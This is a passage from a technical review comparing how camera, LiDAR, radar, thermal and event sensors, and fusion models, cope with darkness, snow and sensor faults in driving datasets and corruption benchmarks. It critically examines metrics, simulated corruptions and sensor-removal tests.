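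Event data helped greatly with people, bicycles and motorcycles, and radar with large metal objects such as cars, buses and trains. LiDAR was best for traffic signs, because their reflective coating returns a strong signal.

### A robot in near-darkness

Zhang, Sier and colleagues (2026), in *TriLICT*, found a much larger night gap in scenes so dark that the camera images were almost black. They drove a small wheeled robot with a colour camera and a LiDAR by day and at night. The LiDAR directly produces images of properties such as distance and reflectivity, and their TriLICT network processes three of these images alongside the colour image. The task was to segment cars and people, and mIoU is averaged over those two classes.

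| Model | Sensors | mIoU, day | mIoU, night | People IoU, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B2 | Camera | 81.6 | 56.2 | 49.0 |
| TriLICT without LiDAR | Camera | 80.6 | 52.6 | 41.6 |
| CLFT-Base | Camera + LiDAR | 79.0 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| TriLICT | Camera + LiDAR | 80.4 | 74.0 | 74.3 |

SegFormer-B2 scored slightly higher than both fused models by day, but at night it scored 15 points lower than CLFT-Base, an existing camera-LiDAR design, and 18 points lower than TriLICT. Comparing TriLICT with its own camera-only version isolates the effect of LiDAR best, because the rest of the network is the same. In that comparison, LiDAR made no difference by day and added 21 points at night.

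The labels probably exaggerate this gap. Annotators could not label the night images reliably even after brightening them, so they labeled the LiDAR data instead, with help from a short-wave infrared camera and a second LiDAR. They then transferred the labels to the camera's view. A model with LiDAR therefore receives the same data the annotators labeled. If the transfer shifted an outline slightly, a camera-only model would lose points for matching the outline visible in its image. But such a shift would not explain the cases that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, in which the camera-only models miss a pedestrian altogether or predict one where there is nobody.

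Pedestrians also walked much closer to the robot in the night scenes than in the day scenes. They covered a median of 3,528 pixels at night, compared with 93 by day, which makes them about six times as tall and as wide in the image. This explains why TriLICT scored higher on people at night (74.3) than by day (66.7). The camera-only result is also worse than it looks, because those models failed on people who were large in the image. The test provides little evidence about performance on distant pedestrians at night.

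Zhang and colleagues trained separate models for day and night, and the night training images came from a single session. A car would need one model for both, or a reliable way to switch between the two models, and it would also have to handle dusk.

### Event cameras on an unlit motorway

Wang and colleagues found much less benefit from fusion in their study of cameras watching a motorway. They used data from a driving simulator because no public recordings pair colour and event cameras on motorways without street lights. On the unlit road, a detector using colour images scored 46.3 mAP, one using events scored 63.7, and one using both scored 65.3, which is 1.6 points more than events alone.

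This is weak evidence against fusion, because the three detectors had different designs. Over all lighting conditions, the fused detector scored 67.7 and the detector using only colour images scored 83.5, so the fused detector was evidently making poor use of the colour images. Wang and colleagues got better results with late fusion. They combined the outputs of the colour and event detectors in a tracker, which follows each vehicle over time and gives more weight to whichever sensor has recently been more accurate. They used a tracking score that starts at 100 and falls with every missed vehicle, false alarm or confusion of one vehicle with another. On the unlit road, the combined tracker scored 76.7, against 68.8 with events alone and 46.4 with colour images alone. By day it scored 85.3, slightly below the 87.8 with colour images alone.

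The simulated event camera also produced cleaner data than a real one would. In weak light, the simulator at first produced so many false events that they hid the moving vehicles, much as happens in real sensors. Wang and colleagues changed its settings to remove about 90% of this noise while keeping over 95% of the events caused by motion. Lowering a real camera's sensitivity, as the MUSES team did, removes genuine events along with the noise.

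### Thermal cameras and DSERT-RoLL

Many researchers who test thermal cameras on real night scenes use MFNet, a set of 1,569 pairs of colour and thermal images from city streets, 749 of them taken at night. In *Seeing Roads Through Words*, Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026) reached 62.3 mIoU on it, while the best earlier method in their comparison reached 61.9. Their system first classifies the lighting, from glare to total darkness, and then combines the two images accordingly. Supplying this classification raised the score from 57.7 to 60.1, and further changes raised it to 62.3.

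For people, however, the new system's IoU of 74.8 was no better than the 75.2 of CMX, a fusion network from 2023. Most of the improvement over CMX came from other classes, such as guard rails, where IoU rose from 8.5 to a still very poor 18.7. These scores also combine day and night, so they don't measure how much the thermal camera helps in the dark.

To compare thermal cameras directly with other sensors, researchers need all of them on one car. According to *R-LiViT* (2025), very few driving datasets combined LiDAR, colour and thermal cameras, and those few offered little support for detecting objects. DSERT-RoLL has since filled much of this gap, with about 22,000 frames from a car carrying colour, thermal and event cameras, a 4D radar and two LiDARs. Cho and colleagues sorted the frames by weather and light. Their main results cover only vehicles, and the following scores are average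 precision for boxes drawn on the image.

| Sensors | Detector | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DEIM | 77.8 | 72.7 |
| Thermal | DEIM | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| Events | DEIM | 69.3 | 53.9 |
| Colour + thermal | GM-DETR | 71.9 | 77.4 |
| Colour + events | GM-DETR | 83.3 | 73.6 |
| Colour + thermal + events | GM-DETR | 82.1 | 82.6 |

With the same detector, the colour camera scored 12 points higher than the thermal camera in normal light and 4 points lower in low light. The low-light gap may be small partly because vehicles, unlike pedestrians, carry their own lights. The event camera scored worst in low light, but adding it to the other two raised the result by 5 points, so a sensor that performs badly alone can still add information the others lack.

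Comparing 3D scores across lighting conditions is risky. A detector using only LiDAR scored 74.7 in normal light and 86.1 in low light. LiDAR hardly depends on daylight, so the low-light scenes must have been easier in some other way, perhaps because of their weather or the distance of the vehicles. The fall in the colour camera's score in low light could therefore understate the effect of darkness. Comparisons between sensors within one condition remain valid. In low light, adding the colour camera to LiDAR raised the 3D score from 86.1 to 87.4, adding radar instead raised it to 88.7, and using all five kinds of sensor raised it to 92.7. As in TriLICT, LiDAR probably has an advantage here, because Cho and colleagues used the long-range LiDAR both to label distant objects and as an input to the detectors.

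Heavy snow caused a far greater loss than low light. On the image-based task with the DEIM detector, the colour camera scored 13.4, the thermal and event cameras each scored less than 1, and all three together scored 16.6. Snow on the lenses is one possible cause of the low camera scores. On the 3D task, LiDAR alone scored 54.1, and adding radar raised this to 70.0, the largest gain from radar in any weather. The test set has only 240 frames of heavy snow, and frames from the same drive look similar, so these figures may depend on a few snowfalls.

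## Tests with artificially corrupted sensor data

In DSERT-RoLL, the heavy-snow and clear-weather frames show different vehicles, so a lower score in snow may be due to the snow or to the scenes. Artificial corruption avoids this problem. Testers take data recorded in good conditions, damage them by a set amount, and compare a model's scores on the same scenes before and after.

### From clean data to a graded test

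The test usually starts from a dataset's validation set, which has public labels but was not used to train the model. A program applies one corruption at one severity level to every frame, then repeats this for each level and each corruption. The original labels remain correct because adding simulated snow, for example, does not change where the cars are. They also include pedestrians whom annotators would have missed in a real night image. However, the test may penalise a model for missing an object that leaves no trace in the corrupted data.

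*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to object-detection datasets, including the Cityscapes street scenes. It kept the rule against training on these corruptions, since the aim is to measure how well a model detects objects under corruptions absent from its training data.

### A simulated night and a simulated snowfall

To simulate night, the program first dims a daytime photograph. RoboBEV, a test suite for camera-based detectors described in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), multiplies brightness by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for its three levels. If a road pixel has a brightness of 100 and a pixel on a pedestrian's coat has 80, a factor of 0.3 reduces them to 30 and 24, so the coat is still 20% darker than the road. Multiplying both values by 3.3 would almost restore the original,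 so dimming alone destroys little information.

Adding noise is the destructive step. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) follows RoboBEV in using Poisson-Gaussian noise, in which the Poisson part imitates shot noise and the Gaussian part imitates read noise. The noise setting is 25 at the mildest level, then 12, then 5. If this setting is proportional to the number of simulated photons, shot noise alone makes the signal-to-noise ratio at the third level less than half of that at the first. The program doesn't change the LiDAR data, so the model receives darkened images with the point cloud from the original daytime drive.

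Snow affects both sensors and takes more steps to simulate. For the images, RoboBEV fills a blank picture with random values, enlarges it so that specks become blobs, and keeps only the blobs above a brightness threshold. It then smears these flakes into streaks, as if they had fallen during the exposure, and blends them with the photograph. At the easiest level, the random values have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5, so about 9% of the values become snow. At the hardest level, about 12% do, and the flakes are larger and more blurred. The simulation ignores distance, so flakes cover a car 10 metres away as thickly as one 90 metres away, whereas real snow would put more flakes in front of the farther car.

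For the LiDAR, Beemelmanns and colleagues simulate snowfall as random particles in the air and treat each as an opaque sphere. The three levels correspond to snowfall of 5, 35 and 70 millimetres an hour. A sphere in the path of a laser pulse can remove a point on a distant car or add a false one close to the sensor. A second calculation models wet ground, which reflects much of the beam away from the car and so returns fewer points.

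The corruption of the camera and LiDAR data should also match. Beemelmanns and colleagues convert the LiDAR fog settings into image settings so that both sensors have a visibility of about 300, 150 or 50 metres. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies snow, fog and motion blur to both sensors at the same severity level. Equal levels represent the same weather only if the two scales are calibrated against each other.

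### The main test sets

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed 27 corruptions for cameras and LiDAR, each with five severity levels. Four imitate weather, ten imitate sensor faults such as noise or missing points, three imitate the effects of motion, eight distort individual objects, and two misalign the sensors in space or time. The team applied them to the validation sets of the driving datasets nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo to create nuScenes-C, KITTI-C and Waymo-C. KITTI lacks the data needed for three of the corruptions, so KITTI-C has 120 corrupted versions of its validation set of 3,769 samples. Both KITTI-C and nuScenes-C remain in use, for instance in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

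RoboBEV's test set is also called nuScenes-C, but it has eight corruptions, all for cameras, and three severity levels. It includes darkness, whereas the weather in Dong and colleagues' set consists of snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight. The corruption closest to night in that set is image noise, which the team describes as a possible effect of low light. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the fusion method Grace-BEV, cite Dong and colleagues' nuScenes-C as the source of five kinds of weather, including night, so their night corruption must come from somewhere else.

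*Robo3D* (2023) covers only LiDAR, with eight faults including fog, snow, wet ground, interference between sensors and missing laser beams. Two later test sets focus on fusion models. *MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues) combines simultaneous camera and LiDAR faults. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (Hao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar set to test RoboMap, a method for drawing road maps from sensor data.

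| Test set | Damaged sensors | Corruptions | Levels | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-C | Camera, LiDAR | 24 | 5 | No |
| nuScenes-C (Dong and colleagues) | Camera, LiDAR | 27 | 5 | No |
| nuScenes-C (RoboBEV) | Camera | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| Robo3D | LiDAR | 8 | 3 | No |
| MultiCorrupt | Camera, LiDAR | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| MSC-Bench | Camera, LiDAR | 16 | 3 | No |
| RoboMap's test set | Camera, LiDAR | 13 | 3 | No |

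### Relative corruption error

Dong and colleagues measure the loss with relative corruption error (RCE), the percentage of the clean score that a model loses:

$$RCE = 100\left(1-\frac{AP_{\text{corrupted}}}{AP_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

Corrupted average precision (AP) is the mean AP over all corruptions and severity levels. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) tested the camera-LiDAR detector Focals Conv-F on 20 of the KITTI-C corruptions. Its AP for cars was 85.92 on clean data and 73.65 on corrupted data, so it kept 85.7% of its clean score, which gives a relative corruption error (RCE) of about 14.3%.

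MVX-Net, another camera-LiDAR detector in the same tests, scored only 67.53 on corrupted data, 6 points less than Focals Conv-F. Its RCE of 14.1 is nevertheless slightly better, because its clean score is also lower, at 78.59. If the clean score of Focals Conv-F fell to 80 and its corrupted score stayed the same, its RCE would improve to 7.9, although the detector would be worse. Thai and colleagues therefore warn against reading RCE without the clean score.

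The average also hides large differences between faults. Focals Conv-F stays above 80 AP under all three kinds of camera noise but falls to 34.56 AP in simulated snow, an RCE of 60 for snow alone.

Adding or removing a few corruptions can change the average considerably. In *MultiCorrupt*, Beemelmanns and colleagues report the share of its clean nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) that a detector keeps on corrupted data. BEVFusion keeps an average of 83.0% over their ten corruptions. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFUSION*, tested BEVFusion on only five of the ten and found that it kept 74.9%. Beemelmanns and colleagues' figures for those same five average 74.8%, so the 8-point gap between the two papers' averages comes from the choice of corruptions.

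### Camera-LiDAR detectors on MultiCorrupt

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five camera-LiDAR detectors. The table lists the percentage of its NDS on clean data that each detector kept, averaged over the three severity levels.

| Detector | Darkness | Fog | Snow | Fewer LiDAR beams | Sensors misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 94.8 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| SparseFusion | 96.3 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 68.9 | 71.4 |
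| BEVFusion | 96.9 | 75.2 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| TransFusion | 98.8 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 63.3 | 68.5 |
| DeepInteraction | 92.9 | 58.3 | 75.9 | 65.5 | 73.1 |

Darkness lowers these detectors' scores by 1% to 7%, and each of the other faults lowers them by at least 16%. TransFusion loses the least in darkness and the most when the LiDAR has fewer beams. It first estimates where objects are from the LiDAR alone, so its good result in darkness partly reflects how little it depends on the cameras. In DeepInteraction, the two sensors' features influence each other early on, and Beemelmanns and colleagues think this lets damage to one spread to the other. CMT, which was trained partly on examples with one sensor missing, is the most robust on average.

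CMT and BEVFusion both score about 69 NDS on the darkened data. This is a smaller share of CMT's clean score only because CMT's clean score is higher.

### Two faults at once

MSC-Bench pairs each of two camera faults with each of three LiDAR faults. In one pair, two, four or five of the six cameras stop working and the LiDAR loses 8, 16 or 20 of its 32 beams. CMT keeps 71.7% of its NDS on clean data with the camera fault alone, 65.2% with the LiDAR fault alone, and 47.7% with both. That is about what the separate results predict, since CMT would keep 46.7% (0.717 × 0.652) if each fault removed the same proportion of the score with or without the other.

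The results for two other detectors are harder to explain. BEVFusion keeps 64.5% with the camera fault, 30.25% with the LiDAR fault, and also exactly 30.25% with both. SparseFusion scores slightly higher with both faults (42.3%) than with the LiDAR fault alone (41.3%). These detectors may not use the cameras once the LiDAR data are sparse, or the camera fault may not have taken effect in the combined tests.

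The LiDAR results also conflict with those of MultiCorrupt, where BEVFusion kept 67.6% of its score, more than twice as much as in MSC-Bench, even though more beams were removed (16, 24 or 28 of the 32). Similarly, BEVFusion kept 88% of its NDS with all six cameras blank in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but 64.5% in MSC-Bench with some cameras still working. Details such as how the program fills in the missing data may matter more than how many beams or cameras it removes, so faults with the same name do not guarantee comparable scores across test sets.

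### Drawing road maps from damaged data

MSC-Bench also tests models that build a high-definition map as the car drives, marking lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road edges. The score is again mAP, but for lines on the map instead of boxes around objects.

In simulated snow, the four map-construction models that Hao, Liu and colleagues tested keep only 20% to 24% of their clean scores, while the object detectors keep 72% to 83%. MapTR, one of the map models, falls from 62.5 mAP to about 12. The team's explanation is that snow hides the road and weakens its LiDAR reflections. This would affect lane markings more than cars, which stand above the road surface. Snow is the worst condition for two of the four map models. For the other two, HIMap and MBFusion, losing camera frames and LiDAR beams together is slightly worse.

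RoboMap changes how an existing map builder fuses its sensors and how it trains. With these changes, MapTR keeps an average of 79.1% of its clean score over 13 corruptions, up from 69.5%. Much of the gain comes from camera failures. When cameras stop working, the share kept rises from 78.7% to 93.5%. In snow it rises only from 19.6% to 23.8%.

The RoboMap study and MSC-Bench report the same snow figure for the original MapTR, but different results for a fault called "Cross Sensor". MapTR keeps 98.5% of its score under this fault in the RoboMap study and 63.3% in MSC-Bench. MSC-Bench describes the fault as lost LiDAR beams, while the RoboMap study describes it as misalignment between LiDAR sensors.

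### Night and snow by severity level

Zhang and colleagues measured how detectors' performance on nuScenes changes with the severity of simulated weather. They tested five kinds of weather, each at five levels of severity. The table compares three detectors.

| Condition (scores in mAP) | DETR3D (camera) | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| Night, level 1 | 21.5 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
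| Night, level 3 | 12.7 | 56.3 | 62.7 |
| Night, level 5 | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Fog, level 5 | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rain, level 5 | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Snow, level 1 | 11.4 | 54.7 | 59.4 |
| Snow, level 3 | 3.1 | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| Snow, level 4 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.0 |
| Snow, level 5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

At the darkest level, the camera-only detector loses 94% of its score, while BEVFusion loses only 7% because the simulated night leaves the LiDAR data unchanged. CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, receives the same input at every level and therefore always scores 56.3.

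BEVFusion scores 62.1 with the darkest images and 56.2 when every camera image is blank, so the dark images still help it. This comparison is a better test of how well it handles dark images than its small loss alone. The darkest images may contain just enough detail to help classify an object that the LiDAR has already located. Two other fused detectors do slightly worse with the darkest images than with blank ones, with TransFusion scoring 60.0 against 61.1 and UniTR 60.7 against 62.4. These two fall just short of the definition of graceful degradation, because a camera that still delivers data slightly lowers their scores.

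The simulated snow corrupts data from both sensors by perturbing the images and by deleting some LiDAR points, shifting others and adding false ones. At snow level 5, none of the twelve detectors in the full comparison scores above 2.6, including the three that use Grace-BEV. Fusion stops helping before level 5. BEVFusion is almost 11 points ahead of CenterPoint on clean data, about equal at level 3 and 5 points behind at level 4. In the heaviest simulated rain, BEVFusion is less than a point ahead.

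### Comparing simulated and real conditions

These results help predict failures on the road only if the simulated damage resembles real damage. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this for camera-only segmentation in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They scored many models trained on Cityscapes, first on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity level 3, then on ACDC's images of real night, fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the real scores rise in an exact straight line with the synthetic ones, and 0 would mean that there is no linear relationship.

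| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The average score across synthetic corruptions is a fairly good guide to which models cope better with real conditions. A single corruption can be a poor guide, even to the real condition it is named after. Synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog less well than synthetic frost does, although the frost corruption pastes pictures of ice crystals over the image. Synthetic brightness scores have a correlation of only 0.270 with performance at night, so they account for about 7% of the variation between models.

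The night result is weak evidence about the darkening recipes, however, because the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C makes an image lighter. A recipe with dimming and noise might do better, but the study did not include one. Even a high correlation shows only that models that do well in one test tend to do well in the other. All of them could still perform far worse in real snow than in simulated snow.

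Dong and colleagues scored ten 3D detectors on the real rainy and night scenes in nuScenes to compare the losses with those under simulated conditions. Fused detectors performed similarly in real and simulated rain: BEVFusion scored 68.7 mAP in real rain and 66.1 in simulated rain. For camera-only detectors, the simulated rain was much too harsh. DETR3D scored 36.3 in real rain, slightly better than in sunshine, but 20.4 in simulated rain.

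Their results for real night differ sharply from Zhang and colleagues' simulation.

| Detector (scores in mAP) | Sensors | Real day | Real night | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Camera | 35.0 | 16.0 | 46% |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 56.7 | 31.0 | 55% |
| BEVFusion | Camera + LiDAR | 67.5 | 39.5 | 58% |

CenterPoint's score does not fall in the simulation, but it falls by 45% on the real night scenes. Darkness does not weaken LiDAR, so those scenes must be harder for other reasons. One possible reason is that some of the ten object classes hardly appear at night, which would make the average over classes unreliable. If these other differences lower DETR3D's score by the same proportion, darkness itself lowers what is left by only about 16%, while even the mildest simulated night lowers DETR3D's score by 37%. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the simulated nights are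 darker than a typical night in nuScenes, which was recorded in cities, where street lamps provide much of the light. An unlit country road could be closer to the darker simulated levels.

Results in simulated snow differ widely between two tests that are both called nuScenes-C. Averaged over five severity levels, BEVFusion scores 62.8 in Dong and colleagues' snow and 28.8 in Zhang and colleagues' snow. The difference lies in the LiDAR data. CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, averages 55.9 in the first test and 27.9 in the second, while DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scores about 5 in both. Dong and colleagues simulated the LiDAR snow with physical models and snowfall rates of up to about 7 millimetres an hour, which is only slightly above the mildest level in MultiCorrupt.

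DSERT-RoLL's recordings of real heavy snow allow a rough check of the simulations. The colour camera almost failed in them, much as in both simulations, but a detector using only LiDAR still scored 54.1 for vehicles. The recordings show nothing like the near-zero LiDAR scores at Zhang and colleagues' heaviest level. Those scores may be realistic for a blizzard, or an artefact of the simulation method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real precipitation, lighting and dirt interact over space and time, and they plan to test on real weather recordings.

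### What a darkened photograph leaves out

Simulated night is also unrealistic in ways that changing the severity cannot fix. Dimming a daytime photograph darkens everything by the same factor, but on a real road, headlights may light up a pedestrian 20 metres away and leave one 90 metres away almost invisible. The daytime photograph also lacks the glare and saturated pixels caused by oncoming headlamps, and its short exposure avoids the motion blur of a night image. MultiCorrupt includes overexposure and motion blur, but it applies one corruption at a time, whereas a single frame from a night drive can combine both with darkness.

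The sky is still the brightest part of a dimmed daytime photograph, so a test using such images would probably not reveal whether a model confuses black sky with black trees. That confusion seems to have greatly lowered the camera-only model's score on MUSES.

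## Removing a sensor from segmentation models

Researchers imitate the complete loss of a sensor by deleting its data from a test set and scoring a trained model on the rest. Segmentation studies have mostly used the DELIVER dataset, and their results depend heavily on how it simulates depth.

### DELIVER and CMNeXt

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the dataset and the CMNeXt model in *Delivering Arbitrary-Modal Semantic Segmentation*. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to produce colour images, depth maps, event-camera data and LiDAR points. The tests use the front view, which has 7,885 frames split roughly equally among cloudy, foggy, night, rainy and sunny scenes.

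About 36% of the frames also contain one of five sensor faults. Three affect the colour camera (motion blur, over-exposure and under-exposure). A fourth shakes the LiDAR by up to 1 degree and 1 centimetre, and the fifth cuts the event camera's resolution to a quarter. No fault affects the depth map, which comes from the simulator's geometry and so is as good at night as by day. The faults also appear in the training frames, whereas the rules of ImageNet-C forbid training on its corruptions.

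CMNeXt processes the colour image in one branch and depth, event and LiDAR data, all converted to images, in a second. At each location, a module scores the features from these three sensors and keeps the strongest, which the model then merges with the colour features. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the colour image is essential, partly because most pretrained networks have learned from colour images.

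| Model (scores in mIoU) | Sunny | Night | Under-exposed camera | LiDAR jitter | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer (camera) | 60.2 | 50.5 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| CMNeXt (camera + depth) | 65.3 | 61.6 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| CMNeXt (all four) | 66.6 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

With all four sensors, CMNeXt beats the camera-only SegFormer by 12 points at night and 23 points when the camera is under-exposed. Depth alone accounts for 11 and 21 of those points, respectively. Small differences between the fault scores mean little, because the validation set has only about 100 frames for each fault except motion blur.

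CMNeXt may score well under LiDAR jitter because it hardly uses the LiDAR, and the removal tests support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues instead took the score as evidence that the model can handle sensor failures.

### Deleting one sensor at a time

Liao and colleagues tested five models, each trained on all four sensors, with every possible combination of sensors. They replaced the data of each missing sensor with zeros. CMNeXt is centred on RGB, GeminiFusion and StitchFusion treat all sensors equally, and MAGIC and MAGIC++ select among them.

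| Model (scores in mIoU) | All four | No camera | No depth | No events | No LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 66.3 | 51.0 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 66.3 |
| GeminiFusion | 66.9 | 54.9 | 16.2 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| StitchFusion | 68.2 | 55.7 | 33.7 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| MAGIC | 66.1 | 58.4 | 42.8 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| MAGIC++ | 67.3 | 58.3 | 41.2 | 67.3 | 67.4 |

Every model in the table loses more points without depth than without the camera. CMNeXt loses 43 without depth, and GeminiFusion, which is supposed to treat all sensors equally, loses 51. Liao and colleagues conclude that RGB-centred models rely too much on the colour image. CMNeXt does lose more without the camera than any other model, but that loss is 15 points, so its dependence on depth is a much bigger weakness.

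A smaller version of CMNeXt shows the same pattern. In the MAGIC++ tests by Zheng and colleagues, its score falls from 59.2 to 39.1 without the camera and to 14.7 without depth. Their table swaps 59.2 and 39.1, almost certainly by mistake, since *MemorySAM* (2025) reports 59.2 for the same model with all four sensors.

Part of each loss is unavoidable, and training a model without the missing sensor shows how much. Zhang and colleagues' version of CMNeXt trained on only the camera and LiDAR scores 58.0, so losing depth should lower the score by about 8 points. The other 35 points of CMNeXt's loss come from how the model trained with depth handles its absence.

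Any2Seg, a model designed for missing sensors, provides a rough baseline for losing the camera. It scores 61.0 without the camera in the comparison in *FuseAdapt* (Zhang and Tan, 2026). By that baseline, CMNeXt should lose about 5 points without the camera, and the other 10 points it loses are avoidable. None of the five models handles missing depth well. Even the best, MAGIC, scores 14 points less than SegFormer does with the camera alone.

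Deleting events or LiDAR changes no score by more than 0.1. Liao and colleagues suggest that these two sensors are largely redundant and that leaving one out could save money. That may be true of the simulated car, whose depth map already gives a distance for every pixel, but it doesn't follow for a real car, which has no such map and often relies on LiDAR for distances.

The result also casts doubt on the claim that CMNeXt benefits from more sensors. Zhang and colleagues based this claim on a rise in its score from 63.6 to 66.3 when they added events and LiDAR to the camera and depth. Yet the four-sensor model still scores 66.3 when both are deleted, so it does not need their data at test time. Training with them may have helped in some other way, or the difference may be chance variation between the two training runs. For the smaller CMNeXt, *MemorySAM* lists 59.6 with camera and depth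 and 59.2 with all four sensors, which is no gain.

### What zeros mean to a network

A network that has always received a working depth map processes a blank one as a very unusual depth map, even though a person would easily see that it contains no information.

Suppose a network has learned to report a car when 0.3 times a camera signal plus 0.7 times a depth signal exceeds 5. Both signals are about 10 when a car is present, so the sum is about 10. If the depth signal becomes zero, the sum falls to about 3, and the network misses a car that the camera shows clearly, because the zero counts as evidence that no car is there. A network trained on the camera alone would have given the camera signal more weight and found the car.

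Real networks have many layers, most of which add constants or rescale their inputs, so a blank image may also produce nonzero features that never occurred in training. Later layers then combine these features with good ones from the other sensors. Setting a sensor's input to zero does no harm if the network has learned to ignore that sensor, as these models seem to do with simulated events and LiDAR.

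A car's software can usually detect that a sensor has stopped sending data, and it has better options than replacing the missing data with zeros. It could switch to a model trained without that sensor, or skip the part of the network that processes the sensor's data, as MAGIC does (Zheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2024, *Centering the Value of Every Modality*). Zero-filling therefore tests a network without fault handling, which is useful but may exaggerate the danger to a complete system.

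How testers remove a sensor can also matter more than which model they test. In Zheng and colleagues' MAGIC paper, CMNeXt's score with all sensors is almost the same as in Liao and colleagues' test, but its scores with sensors removed are very different.

| CMNeXt's remaining sensors (scores in mIoU) | MAGIC paper | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Camera + depth | 50.3 | 66.3 |
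| Depth + events + LiDAR | 46.3 | 51.0 |
| Camera + events + LiDAR | 15.8 | 22.9 |
| Depth only | 0.8 | 50.6 |
| Average of all 15 combinations | 25.3 | 37.9 |

The two averages differ by almost 13 points, whereas the averages of the five models in Liao and colleagues' test differ by at most 8. The two papers' scores for MAGIC agree to within 2 points, so the discrepancy is specific to CMNeXt. It may depend on when the program inserts the zeros. Image networks usually subtract an average brightness from the input, so a zero means black if inserted before that step and medium grey if inserted after it.

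In both tests, CMNeXt's score still drops far more without depth than without the camera. But a depth-only score, such as 0.8 or 50.6, depends as much on the test program as on the model.

### Gaps and noise

In their second test, Liao and colleagues set a random 25%, 50% or 75% of a sensor's data to zero. When the sensor is depth, CMNeXt's score falls from 66.3 to 47.8, 38.3 and 30.1 at those three levels, and to 22.9 when all the depth data is missing. MAGIC's score falls from 66.1 to 44.0 with 25% missing and drops only about one more point after that, so losing a quarter of the depth data hurts it almost as much as losing all of it.

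With a quarter of the depth data missing, all five models score between 44 and 48. SegFormer scores 57.2 without any depth data, so these models would do better with no depth sensor than with one that is 75% intact, possibly because each gap looks like a surface at an impossible distance, with a sharp edge around it. If the gaps are small and scattered, filling each one from neighbouring values before the data reach the network would probably recover much of the loss, but the benchmark does not include this step.

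Gaps in the camera image do less damage. CMNeXt scores 61.0 with a quarter of the image missing and 56.6 with three quarters missing.

In the third test, Liao and colleagues add noise to all the sensors at once. They apply salt-and-pepper noise to 5%, 10% or 20% of the data, along with Gaussian noise for every sensor except the event camera.

| Model (scores in mIoU) | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
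|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 35.2 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| GeminiFusion | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| StitchFusion | 24.9 | 17.1 | 9.3 |
| MAGIC | 24.0 | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| MAGIC++ | 33.1 | 18.3 | 8.7 |

CMNeXt performs best of the models at low noise and worst at high noise. Liao and colleagues argue that the colour image can correct the other sensors while the noise is weak, but that the whole model fails once the colour image is too degraded. This may be right, but the test cannot confirm it, because the depth map becomes noisy at the same time and CMNeXt depends on depth even more than on colour. Adding noise to one sensor at a time would show whether the colour image or the depth map is responsible.

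The ranking at high noise means little because none of the models is usable at that level. GeminiFusion beats CMNeXt only because it still recognises the sky, which contributes 3.0 of its 3.3 points. Even low noise is severe. CMNeXt's IoU for pedestrians is 76.5 on clean data, according to the MAGIC paper by Zheng and colleagues, and drops to 32.9 at low noise, 14.1 at medium and 0.1 at high.

### Removal tests on real recordings

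MUSES, the set of real Swiss recordings, has no depth map, so models tested on it cannot rely on perfect simulated distances. They receive camera, event and LiDAR data. Zhang and Tan's tables include results for CMNeXt when it is trained on exactly the sensors available in the test, and when it is trained on all three but tested without some of them.

| CMNeXt on MUSES (scores in mIoU) | Camera | Camera + events | Camera + LiDAR | All three |
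|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same sensors | 43.4 | 43.4 | 47.0 | 46.7 |
| Trained on all three | 3.5 | 6.6 | 10.3 | 46.7 |

When only the event data are missing, the model trained on all three sensors falls from 46.7 to 10.3. A model trained with only the camera and LiDAR scores 47.0, so the event data added nothing useful to them. Almost all of the 36-point loss comes from the missing input disrupting the network. This is the clearest evidence that a removal test does not measure how useful a sensor is.

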